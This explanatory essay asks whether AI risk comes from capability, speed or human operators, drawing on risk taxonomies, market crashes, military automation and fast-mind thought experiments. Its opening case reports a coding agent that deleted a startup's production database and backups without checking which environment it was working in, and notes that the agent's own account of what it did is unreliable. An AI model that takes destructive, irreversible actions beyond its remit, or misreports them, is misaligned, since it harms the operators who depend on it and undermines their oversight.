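# Whether AI risk comes from capability, computational speed or human operators

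## What capability, speed and operators mean in a threat model

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) attribute the danger to different sources. Some point to capability, such as a system's ability to find flaws in software or guide a novice through dangerous biology. Others point to speed, because a system that acts in seconds can move too fast for people to supervise. Others think the danger comes mostly from malicious or careless human operators. People often combine all three explanations in one warning, although they call for different remedies.

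A small accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, shows how hard capability, speed and operators can be to separate. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line) deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

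The causes of the deletion are more interesting than the nine seconds it took. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, assuming without checking that this would affect only the test environment. The access token (a digital key) carried broad permissions, Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the data was eventually recovered. It also warns that part of the story relies on the chatbot's own description of what it did, and that such descriptions are unreliable.

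The agent may have been too capable, not capable enough, too fast or badly supervised. Each explanation has some merit, and distinguishing between them requires defining some terms.

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and under what conditions. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, define it more loosely as a story of how a particular risk plays out. They also give a stricter version from Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which combines a model of how people come to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work) with a model of how that leads to catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that the term, which has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, implies an attacker. The wider sense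 is more useful for AI because it covers cases like PocketOS, which had a route and a set of conditions but no attacker.

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, even if it never does. Propensity is how likely it is to take a given action in a given setting. The two are easy to confuse because people usually learn about a capability by watching a system use it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, lists the ability to evade human oversight as a capability and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways as a propensity. It separately lists affordances, which are the things a model's configuration and surroundings allow it to do, such as use tools or act without human checks. In the PocketOS case, the agent had the capability to write a valid deletion command, some propensity to run one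 without checking, and an affordance in the form of the token.

Operators largely determine a system's affordances. An operator is whoever sets the system's task, permissions and limits. This can be a user, the organisation that deploys the system, or its developer. Several operators may share one system without knowing much about each other's choices. According to The Verge, the owners of PocketOS had not realised what the token allowed.

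Chin distinguishes hazards of competence, where a model succeeds at something people do not want, from hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. A less capable system can therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on which ability it lacks.

### Four meanings of speed

"Speed" causes more confusion than the other two words, because it covers at least four quantities that can move independently.

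Reaction speed is how quickly a system acts on an event, compared with the time people need to notice and intervene. Nine seconds is therefore very fast at a small software firm but very slow on a stock exchange. A system can react quickly without much intelligence, since a simple program with a fixed rule can respond in a tiny fraction of a second.

Thinking speed is how much reasoning one copy of a system completes per unit of clock time, regardless of the quality of that reasoning. A copy that does eight hours of a person's reasoning in one hour thinks eight times as fast as that person.

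Throughput is the total work all running copies complete per unit of clock time. An organisation can raise it by running more copies, without making each copy faster. A thousand copies working at a human pace do a thousand days' work in a day if the work splits into independent pieces, as when each copy inspects a different program for flaws. They help much less with a long proof in which every step depends on the one before it, because thinking speed limits how fast the proof can advance.

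Pace of development is how quickly new systems become more capable, which is independent of how fast any one of them runs. A developer could release a much more capable model every month even if each one ran slowly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use this meaning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* when they argue that AI systems which automate research could accelerate progress and leave developers "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems.

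Training compute, which is often used in AI regulation, measures none of the four. It is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to make a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once that total passes 10^25 floating point operations (such as additions and multiplications). A cluster of chips performing 10^18 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that total, and a cluster ten times as powerful would take about 12 days. The legal presumption would be the same in both cases. After training, the same model can run slowly or quickly depending on the hardware, but its training compute doesn't change.

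Lawmakers use the figure as a rough stand-in for capability. In a comment in *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter write that the core of the Act's definition is risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They add that the threshold may have been appropriate when only a handful of models crossed it.

### How researchers group the risks

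Up to 2019, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is a system behaving in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both categories and added a third, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that push even competent, well-meaning people towards risky choices. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and on one prominent reading this helped to cause and widen the First World War. The example is neither an accident nor misuse, because the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

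On their account, these perspectives differ in the change each one recommends. Someone who sees misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access. Someone who sees an accident wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. The structural perspective starts from situations where changing any one person would barely change the risk.

Careless operators are hard to place in the older division of AI risk into accident and misuse. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about existential risk ("x-risk"), one commenter places negligent but unintended disasters somewhere between the two. Rohin Shah replies that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for operators because a firm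 that hands out a powerful token without reading the small print intends no harm and may still be at fault.

The Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues divides AI risk into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, though the word is often used slightly more widely for an AI system knowingly acting against what its developer or operator intended. A mistake is harm that the system did not know its outputs would lead to, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting one person or one system would not have prevented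 the harm. The definition of misuse leaves out a developer who uses its own system to cause harm, because it covers only harm that the developer did not intend.

Shah and colleagues stretch "knowingly" to cover any harm whose reason lies inside the system or its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. If the reason lies in surroundings that the system had no information about, they count the harm as a mistake. The PocketOS incident could be both. In Railway's setup, a single volume held live data, which suggests a mistake. If the model had a habit of running destructive commands before checking, that would suggest misalignment. Shah and colleagues say their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, because they define them by which safeguards would help. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argues against separating misuse from misalignment at all.

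Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, took a different route. They collected other people's classifications, 65 of them by the version of 2025, extracted 1,612 risks, and put three causal questions to each. Did a human or an AI system make the decision that caused it? Was the outcome intended? Did it arise before or after deployment? The answers split almost evenly on the first two:

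| Question | Answers, as shares of the risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | human 39%, AI 41%, other or ambiguous 20% |
| Intent | intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, unspecified 31% |
| Timing | before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, unspecified 25% |

These figures are shares of the risks described in the literature. They do not measure how often harms happen or how bad they are, so the near-tie between humans and AI systems only describes the literature. Roughly a fifth of the risks fall under "other" because the source names neither a human nor an AI system as the clear cause.

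### Where speed went

None of these groupings gives speed its own category. The "timing" question in the MIT repository concerns whether a risk arises before or after deployment, not how fast a system runs. The repository has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them by subject into 24 subdomains. One subdomain covers dangerous capabilities and another covers lack of capability or robustness, but none covers speed. Chin characterises risks along seven dimensions (intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order) and leaves out speed, even though one of the lists he reviews includes it.

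That list is in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, where "high velocity" means that a risk can materialise rapidly and potentially outpace the measures against it. The Code classes high velocity as a contributing characteristic of systemic risks, and being specific to high-impact capabilities as an essential one. It covers thinking speed and throughput separately, among the affordances, as computing power that lets a model work faster and as "rapid inference, or parallelisation".

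Other authors give speed a smaller role. Shah and colleagues assume that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is hard, and harder still at machine scale and speed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat speed as something rivals compete for. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, then add "risk amplifiers" that make all three worse. One amplifier is race dynamics, where competitors rush systems out before adequate safety testing, but the speed involved there is mostly the pace of development.

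Leaving speed off the list of causes is defensible because speed does no harm by itself. When an action is already dangerous, speed leaves less time to respond or allows more attempts. But the omission means readers can't tell from the MIT figures what share of the risks would shrink if AI systems ran at a tenth of their speed.

Reaction speed also exposes a gap in the DeepMind scheme. As Shah and colleagues define them, a mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs, while a structural risk builds over a period long enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. Suppose many automated systems react to one another and do serious damage within minutes, with no single system at fault. The harm has a structural cause, but it happens too fast to fit the definition of a structural risk.

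### A formula for repeated attempts

A little probability shows how the sources can combine. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a system makes n attempts at something harmful, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

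1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the chance p that an attempt succeeds is 0.1%, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give about 63%.

Capability raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while speed and the number of copies raise n, the number of attempts. Operators influence whether attempts happen and what they aim at, but so do a system's own propensities, since an agent may try things that nobody asked for. While the overall chance of success is small, multiplying p by ten raises it about as much as multiplying n by ten. For example, a hundred attempts at 0.1% and ten attempts at 1% both give roughly a 10% chance. A mediocre system that tries often can therefore be as dangerous as a better one that tries seldom, unless its p is zero, in which case more attempts add no risk.

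Risk also depends on how quickly people react, even when the system and its capability stay the same. Suppose ten copies each make one attempt per minute, and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. If people need 100 minutes to notice and stop them, the copies make a thousand attempts and the chance of at least one success is 63%. If people need one minute, the copies make ten attempts and the chance is 1%.

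The independence assumption will often be false. If one target in a thousand has a certain weakness, and a system tries the same method a thousand times on one target, the chance of success stays at 0.1% because the weakness is either there or it isn't. If the system instead tries once on each of a thousand unrelated targets, the chance of at least one success is again 63%. Learning also breaks the assumption. Defenders who spot a failed attempt may lower p for the next one, while an attacker who learns from failure raises it.

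The formula has little to offer where one action is enough. The PocketOS agent needed a single call.

### The counterfactual test

For cases like that, the counterfactual test is simpler and works better. It involves judging whether a harm would still have occurred if one source had been different and the others had stayed the same.

At PocketOS, the agent would not have deleted the volume if it had reliably checked which environment the volume served, or if it had been too weak to write the command. More capability of one kind would have prevented the harm, and so would less of another. Stretching the same session to nine minutes would have changed the outcome only if somebody had been watching and able to step in, and the published accounts mention no such person. Because a single call did the damage, the useful delay is a confirmation step before that call, which operators and the cloud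 provider would have to install. On the operators' side, a narrower token would probably have stopped the deletion, and separate backups would have made it a minor problem. Jacobs reports that Crane puts more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's behaviour. Crane may well be right, but he is hardly neutral, since he was the customer who had connected an agent to live infrastructure.

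Better checking by the agent, a narrower token and a confirmation prompt would each probably have prevented the loss on its own, so the absence of each was necessary for the loss. If blame is expressed in shares, each absence gets 100%, because the shares need not add up to 100% when several conditions each had to hold.

The test can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing real causes. If two agents had independently been about to delete the same database, removing either one would not have saved it, so the test would identify neither as a cause. Structural risks pose the same problem because, by definition, no change to a single person or system prevents the harm. When the test finds no individual cause, the cause may be the arrangement as a whole.

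Much also depends on what we change the source to and whether the others would stay the same. People tend to respond to a system's capability by giving it more permissions and less oversight, so a weaker agent might never have received the token.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, a case where the test overturns the first diagnosis. Commentators initially blamed brittle computer vision, a lack of capability. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. With the system off, earlier detection would not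 have triggered the brakes. Leaving the system on would have saved the victim's life, but replacing one engineer might not have, because the replacement would have faced the same pressure.

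## Trading failures and military escalation at machine speed

The PocketOS agent made its mistake once, but a program connected to a stock exchange can repeat a mistake a thousand times a second. Two accidents in US markets, in 2010 and 2012, show how much damage an ordinary fault can do at that speed. The programs involved followed fixed rules and were not AI in the modern sense, so machine intelligence cannot explain the damage.

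### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of software it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

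The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, if anyone switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

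In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The same setting therefore started the new code on seven servers and the broken Power Peg code on the eighth.

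Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 on the morning of 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, meaning it owed shares it did not own.

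Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one account. That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The router therefore stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

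The technician's slip and the missing check were both fairly clearly necessary to start the loss under the counterfactual test. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event.

If the same faulty server had run for the same 45 minutes at a thousandth of the speed, it would have made about 4,000 trades. The loss would have been about $460,000 if it had shrunk in proportion, and probably less, because so few orders would hardly have moved prices. Knight had survived a larger loss in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks kept using test data in live trading. The SEC likewise warns that speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

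The operator's error caused Knight's loss, and speed let it reach $460 million. But Knight made a second error by connecting a very fast router to the market without an equally fast way to stop it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so an automatic cut-off after one minute would have prevented nearly all of the loss without slowing the router.

Capability had little to do with it. The only ability the program lacked was counting, which it had been able to do in 2003.

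### The Flash Crash

Knight's loss had an obvious culprit, but the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 did not. US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. According to the SEC and CFTC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, they then fell a further 5–6% in a matter of minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates US futures markets.)

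The regulators traced the fall to one large sale. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold the contracts as one block, handed the job to a broker, or managed it personally. The trader instead used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

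That rule can reinforce itself. Heavy volume often means many willing buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long, were doing that. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for one burst, in which they traded about 27,000 contracts among themselves and others but added only about 200 to their holdings.

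A simplified model with invented numbers shows how the loop works. Suppose other trading comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. If volume settles at a steady level V, then

V = B / (1 − 0.09m).

Suppose a program's sales make up 9% of total trading volume, and other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands ten times, they settle at 9,000 a minute, even though no new buyers have arrived. Above about eleven times, total volume and the program's sales keep rising.

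The loop probably explains only part of the fall. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, calculated that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. It also noted that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its own market and a large customer, but its figures do not contradict the regulators' account. The program sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts, less than half, between 2:32 and 2:45.

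Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. They used transaction records for more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They identified traders who bought and sold all day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They measured, second by second, how those traders' holdings moved with prices. That relationship showed no statistically significant change as prices fell on 6 May.

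Ordinary behaviour at high speed was enough to empty the market. The fast traders and the slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. FOW reports that during the fall, investors with longer-term reasons to sell sold about 80,000 contracts net, while their counterparts bought about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 was five times what the intermediaries were willing to hold, so prices had to fall until somebody else stepped in.

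It is less clear whether the fast traders made the crash worse. They sold off about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices fell further. In *The Flash Crash*, an earlier draft of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but did worsen it. The published version draws no causal conclusion from the link between the traders' holdings and prices.

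By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. The seller had not changed its behaviour, so the recovery must have come mostly from buyers returning.

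The test is harder to apply here than at Knight. The fund broke no rule and its program worked as designed, although a minimum price would have made it stop selling as the market fell. An earlier sale allows a rough comparison of the effect of speed. The SEC and CFTC note that the same fund had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, partly by hand, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time, selling that many took about 20 minutes. The earlier sale caused no crash, but the market may have been calmer that day.

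In the Flash Crash, removing any one of the 16 fast traders would probably have changed little, but slowing all of them and the fund's program would have given buyers time to enter the market. The crash is an example of the fast structural harm that the Google DeepMind scheme leaves out.

### Limits, bands and pauses

Regulators and exchanges have three main remedies, and none of them depends on a person reacting in time.

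A pre-trade risk limit is a check between a trading program and the exchange. It rejects orders that look like duplicates or would take the firm past a set exposure, and it works as fast as orders arrive. The SEC adopted a rule requiring such limits in November 2010, so the rule already covered Knight in August 2012. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. The review mostly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013). The accident shows the harm that can result when a firm lacks such a limit. It is weaker evidence of how often working limits prevent accidents, because prevented accidents rarely leave a public record.

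A price band rejects orders too far from the current price. Knight had a version of this, set at 9.5%, but it did not apply to the 212 orders behind the loss because they had arrived before the market opened. It would have been of limited use anyway, because Knight's problem was a huge number of orders at fairly normal prices.

Bands would have helped much more in the Flash Crash. Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some traders had left placeholder offers to buy at a penny, never expecting anyone to accept them. When the real buyers withdrew, automatic sell orders were matched with whatever offers were left.

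A trading pause stops everyone at once. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt in any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The best-known success is the five-second pause of 6 May, which CME Group credits with letting traders supply the missing orders. A committee advising the regulators agreed that it had worked but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, was concerned that five seconds could be too short after major news. The pause also covered only futures, and many shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

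Pauses can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator dropped the rule. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. Pauses seem to work better when prices have fallen because buyers are temporarily absent than when many people have real reasons to sell.

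The five-second pause worked because one exchange could stop every participant at once. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, so the pause did not put a human back in charge of the market.

### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied the lesson to war in his book *Army of None* (2018). He warns of a "flash war", in which rival automated systems escalate a conflict before leaders can decide whether they want one.

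In this argument, each side gives its systems authority to respond quickly because a slow response may mean losing them. Each side also keeps its rules secret, so nobody can test how the two sets of rules will interact. When one system misreads a manoeuvre or malfunctions, the other side's system responds as designed. By the time commanders understand what has happened, ships are burning and people are dead, and leaders who never wanted the war may find it politically impossible to back down.

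Competition rewards speed in both markets and warfare, and in both a program may meet opponents its designers never saw. High-frequency traders did nothing unusual during the 2010 flash crash. Similarly, two navies could have automated systems that each behave sensibly in their own trials but badly when they meet.

Other market conditions do not carry over to war, and some of the differences make runaway escalation less likely. A trading program can send a million orders at almost no cost, while a warship carries a limited number of missiles. Missiles take minutes to arrive, and moving troops takes days. Cyber operations, in which software acts against software, come much closer to market speed, as do close encounters between drones or missile defences.

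The remaining differences make war more dangerous. Prices recovered within the hour in May 2010, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Traders mostly want a working market the next day, while an enemy may want to cause confusion. As Scharre points out, war also has no exchange or referee with the power to stop both sides. A state that pauses alone may let its enemy attack unopposed.

Even so, the remedy for Knight's problem carries over to the military better than the remedy for the Flash Crash. A firm can set a pre-trade limit on its own, and a military can likewise limit its own systems to a certain area, period or number of shots. Such limits can't stop the other side, but they cap what one faulty system can do. However, an enemy who learns that a defence stops after 20 shots can send 20 decoys first. The Flash Crash remedy, a simultaneous pause, would need rivals to agree on it in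 advance and trust each other to obey it.

Nobody has fought a flash war yet, so the argument rests on analogy and on what we know about fast, interacting systems. It is strongest for encounters between automated weapons and for the first minutes of a crisis. It is much weaker as an explanation of how a whole war would start, because people still have to take most of the steps from a skirmish to a war.

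### Human approval as a handicap

Not everyone thinks a person should approve each action. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that if a person makes the decision, the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed, because AI can shorten everything before the decision but not the decision itself. An adversary that removes the human step could complete the cycle orders of magnitude faster. In that contest, the author writes, human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage".

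The article accepts that people add value in most military work and does not call for autonomy everywhere. It says the case for autonomy is easier to make in cyber operations than in lethal strikes. It also questions what human review adds, because a reviewer who redoes the machine's work removes much of the benefit of using it, and one who doesn't may add only a signature.

The dilemma is real, but a reviewer also has a middle option, which is to ask where a claim came from or check the one fact it depends on, without repeating the whole analysis. How much harm that delay does depends on the target. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and navies have long had defensive guns that can fire automatically in that situation. If the target is a building, there is usually time to check because it will still be there in an hour.

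Reports from Israel's war in Gaza suggest that human review of targets is sometimes little more than a formality. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published an investigation of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Its sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male. They also said the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

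A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 in an hour. If the system was wrong one time in ten and the reviewer caught none of its errors, about 18 of those approvals would be mistakes. The reviewer formally controls each decision, but the machine's speed determines how quickly they work.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident from 2026 shows how taking longer to check intelligence can prevent a mistake. In the spring, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The report was false. CNN broke the story in September, citing four anonymous sources. Other outlets, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it.

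Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays an account from CNN's sources. An analyst with a special operations command in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely and discovered how the report had been produced.

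One source said the report had "almost started a war". It is hard to know whether that is right, since a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. Brianna Rosen, who directs a cyber technology policy programme at Oxford, told Cybernews, in *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, that the intelligence was "completely an AI illusion". Her description fits the report's main claim but leaves out the analyst who failed to check it.

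A chatbot that read the cargo list correctly would have prevented the incident, and so would an analyst who verified the answer before sending it on. Slowing the chatbot down would probably have changed nothing, because the dangerous steps depended on people, aircraft and a ship, which were already slow enough to give officials the chance to look again. Nobody would have had that chance if the same false finding had gone straight to a system with authority to act on it.

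The incident also weakens the argument that review is always a handicap. The ship was a commercial vessel on an ordinary voyage, so checking the report before launching aircraft would have had little downside. The check that caught the error came late and seems to have depended partly on luck. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports its sources' warning that similar errors had happened before and that the US armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they select targets.

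### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made their strongest promises of human control over nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no equivalent public pledge by then.

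These are political statements with no inspectors, and it is hard to see how an outsider could verify what software a rival runs inside its command system. The American, British and French commitments cover the information that leads to a decision, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A leader could keep full control of the launch order and still act on a false warning, much as the officers in the Middle East nearly acted on a false report.

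The outcome of the best-known nuclear false alarm depended on an officer having time to question the warning. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to assess the warning. He judged that a real first strike would involve many more missiles and reported a malfunction. None of the pledges guarantees officers a minimum amount of time to make such a judgment.

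## A human-like mind run thousands of times faster

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 reacted in a fraction of a second but could hardly think, so they are poor evidence of what faster thinking would add. A better example is a hypothetical mind with the abilities of an ordinary person, running on hardware that lets it think thousands of times faster. Nobody has built one, but the thought experiment changes only thinking speed.

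The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes such a mind in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). It is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it completes a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

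A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience a year in about 32 seconds and a thousand years in just under nine hours. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind writing a thesis would have about four and a half years of unbroken thought in a four-hour afternoon.

Bostrom slightly overstates how long a dropped teacup would seem to fall to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's. He says the fall would take "several hours", enough time to read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A cup dropped from a metre up lands in just under half a second, which would seem like about 75 minutes to the fast mind. For the fall to seem to last several hours, the cup would have to be dropped from nearly six metres.

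The figure of a million comes from comparing hardware with brain cells. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares the book's main title, Bostrom writes that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. The blog post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* gets the same number by supposing that brain-like circuits running at billions of clock cycles per second could compute a thought in about a thousand cycles. But fast parts do not guarantee an equally fast mind. Chatbots run on chips with billions of cycles per second, yet they typically write only tens of times faster than a person talks.

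### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom calls the fast emulation a speed superintelligence, meaning a system that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. He also describes two other forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do. Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it, such as those with otherwise ordinary minds who cannot recognise a simple tune.

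*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes and discussion on this chapter, compares working faster with having more people. Someone who thinks and works ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one person would. A group also has to spend effort on communication and needs a task that can be split into parts. The group's main advantage is that its members know different things, although one fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

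To illustrate the effect of numbers, Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, the planet has 700,000 of them at once. One member of the reading group objects that the amount of scientific work grows with the number of scientists, but their ability to notice and absorb good work does not. By his count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Another member replies that this happened because earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If either is right, a million times as many scientists would produce far less than a million times as much science. A single fast mind would avoid much of the difficulty of noticing and absorbing other scientists' work, but it would still run out of easy discoveries.

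Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually create the others. For instance, a fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one. On his account, all three could therefore ultimately bring about the same things, though they differ in what they can do directly. This is plausible only if the fast mind is already clever enough to start designing a better one.

### Vinge's dog

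Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, raised this problem in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), two decades before Bostrom's book. He calls a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity" and expects "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different. He asks readers to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and then asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

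Running a dog's mind faster would probably not let it do things that are beyond a dog. As in the formula for repeated attempts, a zero chance of success stays zero however often the dog tries. At a millionfold speed-up, the dog would gain a thousand years of experience in nine hours but would still have a dog's mind.

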